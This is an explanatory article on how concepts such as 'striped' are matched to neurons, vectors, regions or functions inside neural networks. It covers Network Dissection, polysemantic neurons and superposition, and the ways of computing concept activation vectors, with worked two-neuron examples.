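# Concepts as vectors in neural networks, compared with neurons, regions and non-linear representations

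## Activations, concepts and four ways to match them

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that explains neural networks in terms people already use, such as "striped" for a photograph of an animal or "malignant" for a photograph of a skin lesion. A neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units, whose settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Between its input and output are long lists of unlabelled numbers, so researchers have to decide what inside the network should count as "striped". *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) finds that most methods represent a concept as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Other methods use a single unit, a region or a more complicated function.

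### What a heatmap leaves out

Researchers developed concept-based explanations because they were dissatisfied with an older method, the heatmap. A heatmap, also known as a saliency map, colours each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to the network's answer. It shows which parts of the image were important, but viewers have to guess what the network detected there.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, examined a network that estimates age from faces. It put three people in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, and all three heatmaps highlighted the area around the eyes. Splitting the heatmaps by concept revealed different reasons for each prediction: large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles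 and tear sacs for the oldest. Similarly, the heatmap for a bird, a Northern Flicker, highlighted its black eye and a red stripe on its head but didn't show whether colour or shape had counted. In the breakdown by concept, the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of the plumage.

The guess can be badly wrong. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes a model that labelled six photographs as a balloon, a racket, a volleyball (twice), a wooden spoon and a rugby ball. The model labelled an image combining crops from all six as "basketball". A person looking at the crops would have struggled to name what the model was detecting in them.

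Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how well people read such heatmaps. They trained classifiers on photographs with captions written into the image, some of them deliberately wrong, and then removed the captions to find out whether each network had relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers saw heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They picked the right one 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment covered only two heatmap methods and one artificial task, so it does not show that heatmaps fail in general, but it does show that people can look at a clear heatmap and still not know what the network relied on.

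Part of the difficulty is that a pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours and shifts with brightness or contrast, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) points out. It is more useful to ask whether "floppy ear" mattered for "labrador retriever" than whether one pixel's colour did. Pixel and concept explanations also combine well. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) draw heatmaps that mark where each concept appears in the image and how it contributes to the prediction.

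However, describing detectors in words can hide differences between them. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, has several detectors that all fit the label "floppy ear" but differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings they respond to.

### Layers, neurons and activation space

A neural network is made of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the numbers in the layer before it. Each neuron in a layer produces one number in that list, called its activation for the given input. A layer with *m* neurons turns every input, such as a photograph, into a vector of *m* activations, or equivalently a point in an *m*-dimensional space. This space is the layer's activation space, and it has one axis per neuron.

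If a layer had only two neurons, its activation space could be drawn on a sheet of graph paper. Real layers are much larger. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes vectors with perhaps 512 entries. Many image networks also run the same neurons on every patch of a picture, so one photograph yields hundreds of activation vectors in a single layer. Researchers can study these vectors separately or join them into one very long vector, as Kim and colleagues do.

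Most concept methods split the network in two at a chosen layer. The first part turns the input into activations, and the second part turns those activations into the output, such as a score for each class of animal. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) calls these parts the "encoder" and the "head".

Two layouts of a two-neuron layer illustrate this for the concept "striped". The four animals come from *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022), but the coordinates are made up. Each point shows one class's typical activations, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis.

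| Animal | Striped? | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes | (4, 2) | (4, 4) |
| Tiger | yes | (2, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Cow | no | (3, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Lion | no | (0, 3) | (4, 0) |

In layout A, the cow is on the horizontal axis and the lion is on the vertical axis. The zebra and the tiger are further out, towards the upper right, and the line between them is parallel to the line between the cow and the lion. In layout B, the animals are at the corners of a square. The zebra is at the top right, and the tiger is at the bottom left, where both neurons are inactive. The lion and the cow are at the other two corners, so one diagonal joins the two striped animals and the other joins the two without stripes.

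### Four pieces of geometry

The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For zebra and tiger in layout A, it is 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 16. The dot product is positive when the angle between the vectors is less than 90 degrees, zero when it is exactly 90 degrees, and negative when it is greater.

*Cosine similarity* is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It depends only on the angle between them and ranges from −1 to 1. In layout A, zebra and tiger score 16 / 20 = 0.8, and cow and lion score 0. Zebra and cow score about 0.89, higher than zebra and tiger, even though a cow has no stripes. Two vectors can therefore point in similar directions without sharing a particular concept.

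A *hyperplane* is a flat boundary with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line on a sheet of paper or a plane in a room. It consists of all points *a* whose dot product with a fixed vector *v* equals a fixed number *t*. The vector *v* is perpendicular to the hyperplane and is called its normal. The hyperplane divides the space into two half-spaces, one on each side.

A *gradient* lists the rate at which an output changes as each activation rises slightly. If a class score equals 3 times neuron 1 plus neuron 2, its gradient is (3, 1). The dot product of the gradient with an arrow of length 1 gives the score's rate of change in that arrow's direction, even when the direction involves many neurons.

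### The four candidates

"Striped" also needs a definition that does not depend on the network. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats a concept as a function that takes an image and returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the concept is present. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs that have the property. Kim and colleagues, like Crabbé and van der Schaar, collect examples with and without the concept. All of these approaches sort inputs into striped and plain. The four candidates below are things inside a layer that might sort them the same way.

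On this view, a concept matches **a single neuron**, whose activation is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) describes an ideal case in which every neuron in a layer matches exactly one concept that people understand. One could then tell whether a concept is present by looking up a single number.

A concept can be matched to a **vector**, a direction in activation space that corresponds to a particular mixture of neurons. The dot product of an activation with this vector measures how strongly the concept is present. *Activation Atlases* compares neurons to letters and combinations of neurons to words, since we learn more about what English can express from its words than from its letters. Vectors are the natural choice if networks represent features as directions in activation space, a claim known as the linear representation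 hypothesis.

**A region.** A concept can also be a part of activation space that contains mostly examples of the concept, with most examples that lack it falling outside. Crabbé and van der Schaar, who introduced the concept activation region, add that two nearby points in a crowded part of the space should fall on the same side of the border. The border can be curved, and the region can consist of several separate pieces. An activation is either inside the region or outside it, and no single direction has to lead from "plain" to "striped".

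**A non-linear function.** The most general candidate is any rule that turns an activation into a number for the concept. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) defines such rules for inputs and also applies them to activations. Experts may write the rule themselves, as they could for the perimeter or circularity of a cell under a microscope, or a model may learn it from examples. The paper requires only that the function be smooth enough to have a gradient, so the direction in which the concept increases can vary across the space.

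### How the candidates contain one another

A neuron is a vector along one axis. In a two-neuron layer, neuron 1 corresponds to the vector (1, 0), and the dot product of any activation with (1, 0) is the activation of neuron 1. A vector can therefore do everything a neuron does, and it can also combine several neurons.

A vector *v* and a threshold *t* define a half-space, the set of all points whose dot product with *v* exceeds *t*. A half-space is one kind of region, with a single flat border. For example, "neuron 1 above 2.5" covers everything to the right of a vertical line. Crabbé and van der Schaar note more generally that their broader condition holds wherever a hyperplane separates the examples of a concept from the rest, but that it can also hold where no hyperplane does. Going from a vector to a half-space loses information, since the dot product measures how strongly a concept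 is present and the half-space records only whether it is present.

Matching concepts to functions includes the other three ways as special cases. The dot product with a fixed vector is a linear function whose gradient is that same vector at every point, so Bai and colleagues can treat the concept vector as a special case of their method. A threshold on a curved function marks off a region with a curved boundary.

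A flexible enough function can learn the concept itself, so the most general candidate is not always the best choice. Given enough examples, such a function might learn to recognise stripes from raw pixels, and its success on a later layer would then be little evidence of what the network had computed. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study of sentence structure by Hewitt and Manning that used a linear probe so that the probe would not learn the grammar task itself. However, a simple candidate can miss a concept that is present.

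### Encoded and used

If a candidate sorts striped from plain animals almost perfectly, that is evidence that the concept is *encoded*, meaning that the part of the network before the chosen layer produces activations with enough information to tell whether the concept is present. Whether the concept is *used* is a separate question, which depends on whether the part after that layer draws on this information to produce the network's output. Lee and colleagues complain that work on linear representations often conflates the two.

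A probe can detect a concept perfectly even when the concept has no effect on the output. Suppose a layer has two neurons, neuron 2 responds only to stripes, and the class score is 3 times the activation of neuron 1. A probe that uses the vector (0, 1) detects stripes without error. But the gradient of the score is (3, 0), its dot product with (0, 1) is zero, and silencing neuron 2 would not change the score for any input.

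Showing that a network encodes a concept takes different evidence from showing that it uses the concept. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) associate encoding with the accuracy of a classifier that separates examples with the concept from examples without it, and use of the concept with the rate at which the output changes along the concept vector. Lee and colleagues want each claim to be about a specific model, location in that model, concept and dataset. They define a concept as linearly represented if some linear function of the activations predicts it with an average error within a tolerance fixed in advance, and as used if a specified change to those activations produces the corresponding change in the model's output.

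A concept can fail this linear test because the layer doesn't encode it at all, or because the layer encodes it in a form that no single vector can pick out. A linear probe alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Gradients are also limited as evidence that the network uses a concept, because they describe only the effects of very small changes to the activations. A researcher who makes a large change and reruns the rest of the network may get a different answer.

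## A concept as a single neuron

The single neuron is the easiest of the four candidates to examine, because a layer has a fixed list of neurons that a researcher can go through one by one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did this by hand in 2015 and 2016. In networks that process text, they found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets and negation.

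More systematic work began with image networks. In these networks, a neuron's activations on all the patches of a picture form a grid called its activation map. Papers on image networks call such a neuron a unit, a filter or a channel.

### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues devised a way to identify a neuron's concept by measurement. They first merged several collections of labelled photographs into one dataset, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, though scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

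They then ran every image through the network and set a threshold for each neuron that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of all positions. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the image and kept the parts above the threshold, which showed where in the image the neuron was strongly active.

Finally, they compared this area with the area of each concept:

overlap score = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them

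Both counts include pixels from the whole dataset. For example, if a neuron is active on 100 pixels, stripes cover 140 pixels, and 40 pixels are in both groups, the score is 40 / (100 + 140 − 40) = 0.2. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest score. They rate a layer by how many different concepts have a detector in it.

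The cut-off is lenient because two areas of equal size reach it when they share just under 8% of their pixels. Other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Even a neuron with a clear meaning gets a low score if Broden has no label for that meaning.

In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the early layers mostly had detectors for colours and textures, while the fifth layer had more detectors for objects and their parts. Human raters looked at the patches that most activated each neuron and judged labels for the neurons that people had already found interpretable. In the fifth layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones.

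### Rotating the axes

These matches would mean little if almost any direction in activation space matched some concept. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that this was the case, after finding no difference between single neurons and random combinations of neurons.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 neurons in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They rotated the activation space at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old ones, and ran Network Dissection on the new axes. A rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it and produce the same outputs. But the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

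The neuron axes are therefore special compared with random directions. But the experiment doesn't compare them with directions chosen to fit a concept, and such a direction could fit the concept better than any neuron does.

How well concepts line up with neurons also depends on training. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, left AlexNet about as accurate as before but with significantly fewer concept detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the axes rotate more easily as the network learns.

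### Testing the labels

Many newer methods label neurons in free text, often written by a language model, so researchers need a way to tell good labels from bad ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 scores for this purpose. It illustrates the problem with a neuron that responds to pets, using a test set of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

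One common check is to look at the images that activate the neuron most and count how many fit the label. Both "pet" and "animal" score perfectly on this check. The opposite check is to count how many images of the concept activate the neuron, and here "pet", "dog" and "cat" all score perfectly. Only the overlap score identifies "pet" as the right label, giving it 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

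Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. They took a correct set of concept labels and either deleted half of them at random or added an equal number of false ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests, including correlation and the overlap score used in Network Dissection. The score that counts how many of the top images fit the label failed. The human check of Network Dissection was similar to that count, so the 71% may include labels that were too general.

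Another approach is to test the label on generated images. *CoSy*, a benchmark described in *LINE* (2026), uses an image generator to make pictures of the concept named in the label, then checks whether the neuron responds more strongly to them than to random photographs. The label "dog" could pass this test for the pets neuron, because the generator would draw only dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues find that tests of this kind favour labels that are too narrow.

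For language models, a popular test has a second model use the label to predict the neuron's activation on each word or word fragment of sample passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model, for which GPT-4 had made such predictions. Those predictions scored 0.160. A rule that ignored the labels and used only the order of the passages in the file scored 0.227, because the five passages with the strongest activations always came first. A score is therefore weak evidence about the label unless it is higher than the score of a rule like this one, though Chen doesn't show that rankings based on such scores are wrong.

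A neuron's label can also change with the choice of test images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* addresses this by resampling the images and giving each neuron a set of possible concepts, with a guaranteed probability that the set includes the right one.

### Tracing one neuron's contribution to an output

Even a perfect label describes only what activates a neuron. Achtibat and colleagues developed Concept Relevance Propagation to trace how the network uses that activation to produce a particular answer.

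Their method extends an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score for one output, such as "dog", and divides it among the neurons that produced it. Working backwards, each neuron *j* passes its relevance *R<sub>j</sub>* on to the neurons that feed into it:

*R<sub>i←j</sub>* = (*z<sub>ij</sub>* / *z<sub>j</sub>*) × *R<sub>j</sub>*

Here *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the activation of neuron *i* times the weight of its connection to *j*, and *z<sub>j</sub>* is the sum of all such inputs to *j*. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 3 and received 4 from one input and 2 from another. It passes back 2 to the first and 1 to the second, so the total relevance stays the same. Repeating this down to the pixels produces an ordinary heatmap.

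Concept Relevance Propagation adds a filter at a chosen layer, setting the relevance of every channel except one to zero before continuing backwards. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the image affected the output through that channel, and its sum shows by how much. The sum is negative if the channel counted against the answer. To find out what the channel stands for, Achtibat and colleagues look at the images in which it was most relevant, rather than those in which it was most active.

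Four channels in the image classifier VGG-16 respond to buttons and keys, so they would get similar labels, but they differ in their relevance to particular classes. All four are active on photographs of both remote controls and laptops. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons have positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts has negative relevance, while for "laptop" the signs are nearly reversed. The fourth channel has little relevance for either class, though it is relevant for "typewriter keyboard".

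The method can also expose shortcuts. It showed that VGG-16 recognised photographs of safes partly by a watermark. Channel 361, one of the channels involved, was also relevant for watermarked photographs of whistles, mops and screws. But the network also used it for a puma's whiskers and for spider webs, so deleting it could remove valid evidence along with the shortcut.

Achtibat and colleagues tested their explanations on people without expert knowledge, with 25 participants per method. Participants judged whether a black border around an image had influenced a classifier. Those given the new explanations were right 89% of the time when it had and 73% of the time when it hadn't, compared with 75% and 53% for the best of four heatmap methods. Participants still rated the new explanations as the least clear.

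People still name the channels by looking at example images. Achtibat and colleagues treat each channel as one concept for simplicity, but accept that concepts generally involve sets of channels.

### Selective neurons and importance

One might expect neurons with a clear preference to matter most to the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this for neurons that prefer one class of image. They measured each neuron's selectivity as

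(*μ*<sub>max</sub> − *μ*<sub>rest</sub>) / (*μ*<sub>max</sub> + *μ*<sub>rest</sub>)

where *μ*<sub>max</sub> is the neuron's mean activation for its favourite class and *μ*<sub>rest</sub> its mean activation for all the others. A neuron that averages 9 for zebras and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then fixed each neuron's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network became.

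Selective neurons were no more important than the rest. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to do less harm, though this came mostly from the early layers. Selective neurons were also no more important in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

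These results measure selectivity for classes, and Morcos and colleagues note that they did not test selectivity for features. If most classes in a dataset are animals, for example, a neuron that responds equally to the eyes of all of them would detect eyes well but have low class selectivity.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirms that removing one neuron barely affects a network's overall accuracy, but finds that it severely reduces accuracy for some classes.

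### Neurons with several meanings

The main objection to treating single neurons as concepts is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows one neuron that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots, and another that responds to people and to brackets. It is not always clear whether a neuron is polysemantic. A neuron that responds to "airplane" and "airport" has one meaning or two, depending on whether "aviation" counts as a concept.

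Estimates of how common these neurons are depend heavily on the definition. For each class of text, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selects the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations, and it counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is selected for more than one class. The selections for positive and negative film reviews overlap by more than 60%. But two random selections of this size would overlap by about 30%, and a neuron that responds strongly to any film review would also count as polysemantic.

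One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents feature A as (1, 0), feature B as (0, 1) and feature C as (0.7, 0.7). Each neuron then responds to two features. The rest of the network can distinguish the features as long as only one is present at a time. If A and B occur together, however, the activations are (1, 1), which points in the same direction as C. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

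*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies small artificial networks in which some neurons develop one meaning and others in the same layer develop several. Real networks also contain both kinds. In GoogLeNet, polysemantic neurons, those with several meanings, become more common in later layers.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports that real language models represent the phrase "social security" with several polysemantic neurons rather than a single dedicated one. Each of these neurons also responds to other inputs, but those inputs differ from neuron to neuron. The sum of their activations therefore distinguishes the phrase, even though some other inputs activate individual neurons more strongly.

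A shortage of neurons may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* cites Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that a network's random starting weights can produce them even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

### Single filters against combinations

A concept can be easy to read from a layer even though no neuron in that layer matches it, as in Layout A, the two-neuron example from the previous section.

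| Animal | Striped? | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Tiger | yes | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Cow | no | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lion | no | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Any threshold on neuron 1 low enough to include the tiger, at 2, also includes the cow, at 3. Neuron 2 has the same problem with the zebra and the lion. The sum of the two activations is 6 for both striped animals and 3 for both plain ones, so any threshold between 3 and 6 separates the two groups. This sum is the dot product of the activations with the vector (1, 1).

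Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, checked how often real networks represent a concept with a single neuron. Using AlexNet and the Broden images, they looked for the single filter that best matched each concept. They also learned a weight for every filter in the layer, so that the weighted sum matched the concept as well as possible. They then compared the two on held-out images, both at marking the pixels that showed the concept and at telling whether it appeared anywhere in the image.

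The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter.

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Recognising presence | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

A vector can do everything a single neuron can, so in principle the combination should never do worse. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the exceptions to difficulty in learning the weights. In layer 5, the combination was worse at recognising whether a concept was present for 133 concepts, and 103 of these had at most 20 positive training examples. In the pixel task, very small objects also caused difficulty.

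Even for simple concepts such as colours, combinations of filters scored up to four times as high as single filters. The best single filter for "dog" often missed dogs because its activation never passed the threshold. Galleries that show only the images with the highest activation for a filter leave out these misses.

Most concepts needed only some of the layer's filters. For recognising whether a concept was present, using layer 5's 256 filters, performance levelled off at about 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. In the pixel task, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

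Some filters also matched several concepts. In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were the best match for at least 20 concepts in the pixel task, and a similar share were the best match for at least 30 in the other task. One filter in layer 5 responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Such a filter may have a single meaning that is missing from the list of labels, so matching several labels doesn't prove that a filter has unrelated meanings.

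Concepts were often spread over several filters, but the filters that matched a concept well on their own tended to contribute most to the combination. In layer 5, how well a filter alone matched a concept was significantly correlated with its weight for 82% of the concepts.

### What the neuron has in its favour

A neuron's direction is fixed before anyone collects examples, whereas a learned combination of neurons depends on the examples used to fit it. Researchers still need labelled images to name a neuron, and a poor set of images can lead them to the wrong name.

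A neuron is also a unit of the network's computation. In most networks, each neuron applies its own non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero, to a single number. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this step gives the neuron axes their special status, which may also help explain the result of the rotation experiment.

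Researchers looked for the smallest set of components that would let the language model Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "the parents are". When they used neurons directly after the non-linear step, about 200 were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. Earlier studies had often measured the same part of the model one step later, after it had mixed the neurons together. Measuring there required about 100 times as many components. The neuron sets were about as small as sets of sparse autoencoder features, which are vectors that a second network learns.

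Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found even smaller groups in the same model. Six neurons in six layers make it follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Removing all six changed the model's predictions drastically. The predictions stayed nearly the same when the researchers instead switched off all 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four others that rank among the most important for more than 20% of all prompts.

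Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage. Experiments that remove neurons one at a time, like those of Morcos and colleagues, can therefore miss neurons that matter as a group. Such small groups also account for only part of what the model does. With groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts.

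## A concept as a vector learned from labelled examples

A weighted combination of neurons can match a concept that no single neuron matches. Kim and colleagues learn the weights from labelled examples and call the resulting vector a concept activation vector (CAV).

### Building a concept activation vector

For the concept "striped", the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect positive examples, such as photographs of striped objects, and negative examples, such as random photographs. Together they form the probe dataset.
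2. Run every example through the network and record its activations at one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the positive activations from the negative ones. The classifier learns a weight vector *w* and a number *b*, and it labels an activation vector *a* "striped" when *w* · *a* + *b* is above zero.
4. Take *w*, usually rescaled to length 1, as the CAV. It is the normal to the hyperplane *w* · *a* + *b* = 0 and points towards the striped side.

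Learning the vector doesn't change the network, and the examples can come from outside the network's training data. In some experiments, Kim and colleagues used only 30 images from a search engine.

The negative examples help define the concept. With random photographs as negatives, the vector for "striped" may partly reflect patterned surfaces in general. Kim and colleagues therefore also train "relative" CAVs, for example with dotted and meshed textures as the negatives, so that the vector reflects what distinguishes stripes from other patterns.

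The vector can also capture any other difference between the two groups of examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, worked with photographs of faces in which smiling people usually had a bolder watermark. A vector learned from bold and faint watermarks across the whole collection would partly represent smiling. They avoid this by taking examples from only one class, such as smiling people, so that the groups differ mainly in the watermark.

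Ranking new images by their cosine similarity to a CAV can show what it has captured. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, which are common on business suits.

### What held-out accuracy shows

The classifier's accuracy on its own training examples is almost no evidence that the layer represents the concept. When a layer has far more neurons than the probe dataset has examples, such as 100,000 neurons and 120 images, a hyperplane can nearly always separate the groups, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on examples held out of training.

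High accuracy on held-out examples shows that the layer encodes something that distinguishes the two groups, and that one direction is enough to read it. This may not be the intended concept. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) point out that "beard" and "necktie" get similar CAVs in a collection of celebrity photographs because both often appear in pictures of men. High accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

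Accuracy also depends on the choice of negatives. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) studied a network that classifies chest X-rays. Accuracy fell when they replaced random negatives with X-rays whose reports ruled the concept out. They had expected cleaner results, and attributed the drop to a problem with how those images were sampled. Schnoor and colleagues note that group sizes matter too. If 95 of 100 test images are plain, a classifier that always answers "plain" is 95% accurate.

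### Classifiers and means

There are several ways to compute the vector. In the formulas below, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the activation vector of example *i*, and the example's label *t<sub>i</sub>* is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent.

**Support vector machine (SVM).** This is the most common choice. It picks the *w* and *b* that minimise

average of max(0, 1 − *t<sub>i</sub>*(*w* · *a<sub>i</sub>* + *b*)) + *λ* × length of *w*

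The first part is zero for examples far enough on the correct side of the boundary, and it grows as an example falls further short of that. The second part keeps the weights small, and the researcher sets its influence with *λ*.

**Logistic regression.** This method models the probability that the concept is present as

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*w* · *a* + *b*)</sup>)

and picks the *w* and *b* that make the observed labels most probable. A third option, ridge regression, fits *w* · *a* + *b* to the labels by minimising the squared errors, again with a penalty on large weights.

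**Difference of means (PatternCAV).** Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, turn the problem round. Instead of predicting the label from the activations, they predict each neuron's activation from the label. The best-fitting slope for a neuron is the covariance between its activation and the label, divided by the variance of the label. With labels of 0 and 1, the slopes for all the neurons together form the vector

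*v* = *m*<sub>+</sub> − *m*<sub>−</sub>

where *m*<sub>+</sub> is the mean activation of the positive examples and *m*<sub>−</sub> that of the negative ones. There is no *λ* to set.

**FastCAV.** Schmalwasser and colleagues subtract the mean of all the examples, *m*, from the mean of the positive ones and rescale the result to length 1. Because *m* lies on the line between the two group means,

*m*<sub>+</sub> − *m* = (share of negative examples) × (*m*<sub>+</sub> − *m*<sub>−</sub>)

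FastCAV and PatternCAV therefore point in exactly the same direction when they use the same examples, so findings about the direction of one also hold for the other.

In layout A, the two-neuron example from the first section, the zebra is at (4, 2) and the tiger at (2, 4), so the mean of the striped animals is (3, 3). The cow at (3, 0) and the lion at (0, 3) have a mean of (1.5, 1.5). The difference of means is

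(3, 3) − (1.5, 1.5) = (1.5, 1.5)

FastCAV starts from the overall mean, (2.25, 2.25), and gets (0.75, 0.75), which is half as long. An SVM also finds the direction (1, 1) here, with a boundary halfway between the two groups. (In layout B the two means coincide, so the difference is zero and gives no direction at all.)

### Why the best separator can point the wrong way

In layout A the methods give the same direction, but they estimate different things. A classifier estimates the *separating direction*, along which the two groups overlap least. The difference of means estimates the *concept direction*, along which activations move when the concept is added to an input. Pahde and colleagues took this distinction from brain imaging, where Haufe and colleagues explained in 2014 that a classifier's weights reflect noise and unrelated signals as well as the signal of interest.

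Suppose neuron 2 responds only to brightness, while neuron 1 responds to brightness in the same way but its activation is 1 higher when there are stripes. For the concept "striped", brightness is noise that both neurons share.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, dark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Striped, bright | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Plain, dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, bright | 4 | 4 | 0 |

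No threshold on neuron 1 separates the striped images from the plain ones, because the bright plain image scores 4 and the dark striped one only 1. Subtracting neuron 2 cancels the brightness and separates them perfectly, so a classifier learns the vector (1, −1). But stripes have no effect on neuron 2, and subtracting the mean of the plain images, (2, 2), from the mean of the striped ones, (3, 2), gives the vector (1, 0). The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so they are 45 degrees apart.

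Stripes do not reduce neuron 2's activation, even though the classifier's negative weight on that neuron helps detect stripes. Adding the difference of means to the bright plain image's activations changes them from (4, 4) to (5, 4), exactly the activations of the bright striped image. Moving half a step along the classifier's vector instead gives (4.5, 3.5), the activations of a striped image that is also slightly darker.

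Pahde and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two neurons. Of all the vectors that keep the group averages equally far apart, logistic regression and SVMs tend to learn the one along which the examples in each group vary least. In the example, if each neuron also had independent noise that varied as much as the brightness, this vector would be (1, −0.5), with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the concept direction. The less noise the neurons share, the closer the learned vector is to the concept direction.

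For any number of neurons, a classical method called Fisher's discriminant gives the separating direction as

*w* ∝ Σ<sup>−1</sup>(*m*<sub>+</sub> − *m*<sub>−</sub>)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies within the groups and how the neurons vary together. Multiplying by its inverse turns the vector away from directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the two directions coincide if the activations within each group vary equally in all directions.

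Differences in scale between neurons can also make the two vectors point in different directions. For example, with two neurons, the difference of means and the classifier's weights might both point along (1, 1). If the first neuron's activations were ten times as large, the difference of means would point along (10, 1). Logistic regression without a penalty would make the same predictions as before by shrinking the first weight, so its weights would point along (0.1, 1). The cosine similarity between the two vectors would fall from 1 to about 0.2.

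### Alignment in real networks

Pahde and colleagues measured how far classifier vectors deviate in practice from the true direction of a concept. They made pairs of images that differed only in one concept by printing a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of hands, and swapping one body part, such as the beak or wings, on computer-generated birds. For each pair, they took the difference between the two activation vectors as the true direction.

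They then compared SVM vectors with differences of means in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. In every layer and for all three kinds of image, the difference of means had the higher cosine similarity to the true direction, while the SVM vector separated the groups better. Rescaling the activations before training brought the classifier vectors closer to the true direction, but they still did worse than the difference of means. The difference of means also held up better when the researchers reduced the number of positive examples or mislabelled some of the negatives.

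The neurons with the largest weights in the difference-of-means vector for "timestamp" responded to timestamps, but several of those with the largest weights in the SVM vector responded to unrelated features.

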